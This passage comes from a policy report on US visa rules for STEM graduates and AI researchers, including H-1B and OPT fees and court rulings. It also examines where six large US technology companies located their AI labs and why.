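Congress has not adopted the main proposals. The House voted to end the country limits on employment green cards in 2019, and the Senate passed a different version in 2020, but the two chambers never agreed on a text. In 2022 the House voted to exempt many people with advanced STEM degrees from the green card caps and to create a visa for entrepreneurs. The final law, the CHIPS and Science Act, included neither measure.

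Proposals that needed only a government decision did better for a while. The Biden administration revived the International Entrepreneur Rule in 2021 and issued guidance in 2022 that made it easier for STEM specialists to qualify for "extraordinary ability" visas. A federal appeals court also upheld OPT that year.

Since September 2025, policy has moved in the opposite direction. That month President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers hired from outside the country. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the fee in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. He found it to be an illegal tax, as Bloomberg News explains in *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026). In July 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling, Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000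 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Trump renewed the order anyway and added further limits on hiring, according to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026). A California judge then struck down the agencies' policies for carrying out the fee because the agencies had not followed the required procedure, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

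Meanwhile, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the cap, to help pay for the immigration system. The original order applied to people hired abroad, but this fee would also apply to graduates already working in the United States on OPT. Universities would not pay it for their own staff, since they are exempt from the cap. The fee still appears to be a proposal.

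DHS also changed the lottery in a rule published in December 2025. A job at the highest of four official wage levels gets four entries, and a job at the lowest level gets one. Arnold and colleagues had expected a preference for well-paid jobs to help the AI sector. But the levels compare a salary with others in the same occupation and area, so a new graduate may count as low-paid even on a high salary. Three years of OPT still give that graduate three chances in the lottery, but the odds each time may be lower than for someone in a higher-level job.

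In *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), DHS proposes charging $70,000 for a graduate's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. With the proposed H-1B fee, taking one STEM graduate from university to an H-1B would cost $203,265 in charges. DHS argues that reducing fraud matters more than any harm to employers or universities, according to Alonso's *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). Alonso's *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (2026) reports that colleges told DHS they could not afford the fee and that passing it on to students would limit OPT to those who could pay. Many also objected that it would punish people who use the programme lawfully. A flat fee does fall on honest and dishonest applicants alike, and Arnold and colleagues made much the same objection to broad screening.

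The fixed limit on student stays that they opposed in 2019 also returned. In July 2026 DHS issued a rule that would have admitted most students for no more than four years at a time and required them to apply for any extension. Judge F. Dennis Saylor struck it down in November, finding it arbitrary and beyond the department's authority, according to Rahman's *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*. DHS had defended the rule as a protection against fraud and threats to national security, but the court found that DHS had not shown how the benefits would "outweigh the immense costs of abandoning the existing system". UE, a union that opposed the rule, quoted that passage in its statement *Federal Court Overturns Rule Limiting International Higher Ed Workers’ Stays in U.S* (2026). Union officers said that hardly anyone finishes a PhD in four years.

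Policy on Chinese students has been less consistent. In May 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military modernisation, and President Biden kept the ban. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Ryan Fedasiuk estimated in a 2021 CSET paper that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. It is narrower than a ban on a whole nationality, but a tie to an institution is weak evidence of what a given student will do. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a much broader plan to revoke Chinese students' visas, including those of students in "critical fields". Three months later Trump said the United States would admit 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled.

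## Where did US technology companies do AI research, and why there?

A company that cannot get a visa for a researcher can sometimes hire them in another country. Zwetsloot and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2019, but there was little public data on where American companies did their AI research. Heston and Zwetsloot set out to collect this data for Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They chose these six based on their research spending, patents, purchases of AI startups and membership of professional AI organisations.

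They found 62 AI labs, 42 of them outside the United States. But 68 percent of the companies' AI staff worked inside the country.

### Counting labs and staff

Heston and Zwetsloot searched company websites and news reports for labs, then checked their lists with company representatives. They accepted each company's view of what counted as "AI" and as a "lab". The data include no Amazon or Apple labs because Amazon had begun moving its AI researchers into product teams in 2014 and Apple did not discuss its AI research in public.

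The staff figures come from LinkedIn in May 2020 and cover all six companies. Anyone who listed at least one of 46 skills counted as AI staff. The skills ranged from PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, to "data science" and "chatbots". The list was deliberately broad to avoid missing people who did AI work. Heston and Zwetsloot treated 500 people as roughly 0.5 percent of the total, which implies close to 100,000 AI staff. That is several times Element AI's estimate of 22,000 PhD-level researchers worldwide, so most of the staff counted were probably not researchers.

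The labs were in 17 countries. Of the 20 in the United States, six were in Silicon Valley, four in or near New York and four in or near Seattle. Europe had 19 percent of all labs, China and Israel 10 percent each, and India 8 percent. There were a few in Africa and none in Latin America. The staff were much more concentrated, with 46 percent working in the San Francisco and Seattle areas, where five of the six companies have their headquarters.

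The lab count depends partly on how companies name their teams. Google had three groups in Montreal (Google Research, Google Brain and DeepMind), and each counts as a lab. If they counted as one, 40 of 60 labs would be abroad, still two-thirds. Combining teams this way would have to remove 22 foreign labs and no American ones from the count to produce an even split.

The labs' different sizes are a bigger problem. Facebook's Paris lab opened with six researchers and later grew more than tenfold. Another Facebook "lab", in Tel Aviv, was a team of ten people improving an internal interface, while DeepMind had hundreds of staff at its headquarters alone. A count of labs therefore shows how widely companies have spread their research, but not how much of it they do abroad.

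The staff count probably overstates the American share, because about 44 percent of people in the United States used LinkedIn, compared with 3 percent in China. That gap is probably smaller among employees of American companies. Including subsidiaries and affiliates lowers the American share from 68 to 64 percent. The staff data also include Amazon and Apple, which the lab data leave out. Amazon had 19 percent of the AI staff, but even if all of them worked in the United States, about 60 percent of the other five companies' AI staff did too.

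Spending figures also suggest that most research stayed in the United States. Branstetter, Glennon and Jensen (2019) reported in *The Rise of Global Innovation by US Multinationals Poses Risks and Opportunities* that American multinationals in all industries raised their foreign research and development (R&D) spending from about $15 billion in 1997 to more than $55 billion in 2015. But the domestic share of their R&D fell only from 92 percent in 1989 to 83 percent in 2015.

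### What the labs worked on

Heston and Zwetsloot also recorded what kind of work each lab did. They defined basic research as pursuing foundational breakthroughs in AI, applied research as using AI research on known problems, and experimental development as creating prototypes and products. More than half of the labs did at least two of these, and 41 of the 62 did some basic research.

About 85 percent of labs in North America and Europe did some basic research, and fewer than 15 percent concentrated on development. In other countries, including India and Israel, a large majority of labs concentrated on applied research or development. One exception was Google's AI centre in Beijing, which Google said at launch would focus on basic research.

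The evidence for these labels is thin. Heston and Zwetsloot relied on press releases, news coverage and company websites, and did not visit labs or interview the people who ran them. They recorded Google's Bangalore lab as doing all three kinds of work because Google promised fundamental research, projects in fields such as healthcare, and improvements to its apps when it announced the lab. In such announcements, companies describe what they hope to do, and they choose terms that will attract recruits and please the host country.

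The regional pattern may also partly reflect differences between companies. Facebook's labs did almost only basic research, while Microsoft's were more likely to do development. Microsoft and IBM were also proportionately more active outside North America and Europe than Facebook and Google were. With only about six labs in China and five in India, it is hard to tell whether a lab did development because of its location or its owner.

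### Talent, markets and cost

Companies nearly always said they had gone abroad for talent. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said of its new labs that "we're basically going where the talent is". A Google spokesperson said the main reason was talent, including people willing to move to the area. Hsiao-Wuen Hon, who ran Microsoft's research in Asia, said Microsoft could not hire enough people in the United States and did not expect all the best researchers to move there.

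Companies have reasons to give this answer whether or not it is the whole truth, since it flatters the host country and the people they want to hire. But the locations of their labs give it some independent support. Heston and Zwetsloot found that 38 percent of the regions with an AI lab also had at least one of the world's top 50 universities for AI. That share is high given how few regions have such a university, though most regions with a lab had none.

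Cost probably matters more than companies admit. In a 2013 National Science Foundation survey, American information and communications technology companies spent nearly twice as much per R&D employee at home as abroad. Some governments also offer tax breaks or free office space. But analysts doubted that savings alone would persuade a company to open a lab where it could not find good researchers. The two motives are hard to separate because companies want good researchers they can afford.

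Access to markets seemed less important for new AI labs, though it may have mattered indirectly. In China, most of the few foreign R&D centres that did basic research had started by developing products for local customers. Some labs also ended up where they did because a company bought a startup whose founders had already chosen the city. Microsoft expanded its research in Montreal after buying Maluuba, and Google acquired DeepMind in London.

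### Did visa limits push research abroad?

Companies disagreed about how much American visa policy mattered. A Microsoft Research representative told Heston and Zwetsloot that some of its recruits in China and India were "the exact same people we would normally be hiring" in American cities, but could not get visas. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, said Canada organised immigration better than the United States, but that this "didn't factor into" the decision to open a lab in Montreal.

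The two statements are compatible, because Microsoft was explaining whom it hired and LeCun was explaining why Facebook opened a lab. Both companies also had an interest in how the public saw the issue. Heston and Zwetsloot concluded that looser visa rules would lead companies to do more AI research in the United States, but that some would stay abroad. They based this on company statements and earlier economic studies, and did not test whether visa limits caused any of the 62 labs to open.

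The best causal evidence comes from one of those economists, Glennon, whose 2020 paper *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* matched applications for H-1B visas to confidential government data on 2,263 American multinationals. She first examined the cut in the annual cap on new H-1B workers from 195,000 to 65,000 in the 2004 fiscal year. The cut should have most affected companies that had relied heavily on the visas. Their employment abroad rose 27 percent more than that of companies that had not used the visas, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the cut.

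Something else, such as the end of the dot-com boom, might have affected the heavy users differently, so Glennon also used the random results of the 2007 and 2008 visa lotteries. Companies with more unfilled H-1B positions, relative to their American workforce, expanded faster abroad. On average, they added about 0.4 foreign jobs for each unfilled position. For companies already operating in at least 15 countries, the figure was about 0.9. The six companies in the CSET study all operate in many countries, so the higher figure probably fits them better.

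The growth at companies' existing foreign operations was in R&D jobs. The visa limits had the strongest effect in China, India and Canada. Most H-1B applicants came from China and India, so companies could hire people in their home countries. Glennon thought that in Canada, companies were often hiring the same immigrants they had wanted to bring to the United States. Heavy users of the visas were also 10 percent more likely than non-users to start R&D in a new country.

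The average company, though, moved fewer than half of the lost positions abroad. Glennon found no increase in American employment to make up for the rest, so these companies grew less than they had planned.

Her data cover all industries and end in 2014, before Facebook opened its lab in Paris and Google opened its labs in Beijing, Accra and Bangalore, so they can't show why any of those labs opened. But they make it much more likely that Microsoft's explanation was true of many companies, and they support Heston and Zwetsloot's conclusion better than the company statements do.

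### The dispute over labs in China

About six of the labs were in China, and most of the political argument was about them. In March 2019, General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accused Google of indirectly helping the Chinese military. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disputed the charge and said the company had "cleared up any misunderstandings".

Microsoft had done research in Beijing since 1998. Heston and Zwetsloot quote an industry expert who thought China's AI sector would have developed much later without Microsoft's lab. A Microsoft representative replied that China "would be where it is now regardless" of what the company had done there in the early 2000s.

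There is good evidence that American companies' labs train local researchers. According to Branstetter and colleagues, patents from foreign companies' research in China at first relied heavily on inventors outside the country but later came more often from Chinese teams alone. Some partnerships also brought companies close to the Chinese state. Microsoft, for example, set up an AI development centre in Shanghai with INESA, a state-owned enterprise.

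But this does not show that the Chinese military benefited, or that China would have fallen behind without the labs. American companies gained from them too. In 2015, four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing lab published ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and companies around the world adopted it. One of the four later joined Facebook in the United States, and the other three went to Chinese companies. If Microsoft had closed the lab earlier, it might have kept some expertise from China, but it would also have lost the lab's research.

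Heston and Zwetsloot thought their data could help officials judge how a new restriction would affect the companies and see where the United States might build joint research with its allies. They left open two questions that matter more to the security dispute than the number of labs: how well companies control access to research in their foreign labs, and who owns the results of work with a local partner.

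### How the map has changed

Microsoft has kept its research lab in China while moving some of its people elsewhere. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that up to 40 researchers might move from Beijing to a new lab in Vancouver, according to The Logic's *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver*. Microsoft disputed this and said it would staff the lab from around the world. The South China Morning Post (2024) cited a report that Microsoft had offered to relocate 700 to 800 China-based staff, most working on machine learning. Microsoft said the offer affected only "a small number of employees".

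American officials also asked whether Microsoft could keep running a 200-person lab in China, according to the technology site Fudzilla. Microsoft said it kept researchers there away from politically sensitive work, and its head of research, Peter Lee, denied that anyone was pushing to close the lab. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* page still lists Beijing and Shanghai, along with Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. Microsoft Research says the Singapore lab opened in July 2025 and was the company's first in Southeast Asia.

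Microsoft's other business in China has shrunk. A Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026) reported that the company closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures there in five years and considered leaving altogether in 2023. China provided only 1.5 percent of its revenue. People familiar with the decision said Microsoft stayed partly to keep access to Chinese engineers, which supports the talent explanation. They also said it had a profitable business serving Chinese companies that operate overseas, so the market still mattered.

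Export controls have become more important since the CSET study. Heston and Zwetsloot did not assess them, but cited an IBM executive who called them relevant but "not a tier-one factor" in choosing research sites. By 2026, the controls were limiting the technology that Microsoft's engineers in China could use, according to China Money Network's *Microsoft’s Strategic Moves in China Amid Geopolitical Tensions* (2026). Microsoft moved some of its best people abroad, but many others refused to leave and joined Chinese universities and companies. There are no figures for how many did. If the number is large, controls meant to keep technology from China have also supplied Chinese employers with people Microsoft trained.

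IBM has gone further by closing labs in China. It closed its China Research Lab in Beijing in 2021, according to the financial site Eulerpool. In August 2024 it announced the closure of two more labs with nearly 1,700 workers, according to Caixin's *IBM Pulls R&D Units Out of China* (2024). These were its last research centres in the country, according to Trivium China's *IBM closes China research centers* (2024). The likely reasons include both security and weak sales, as IBM's revenue in China had fallen by nearly 20 percent in 2023.

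A new count would also have to account for changes in the companies. Google merged its Brain and DeepMind groups in 2023, which would reduce its number of labs even if nobody had moved. The study's six companies also no longer include all of the most important American AI developers. Anthropic did not exist when the study came out, and OpenAI was still small. Both now build leading models and have headquarters in San Francisco and offices abroad, including in London and Zurich. Criteria such as patents and startup purchases favour large, established companies, so a new study that used them might still miss an important young developer.
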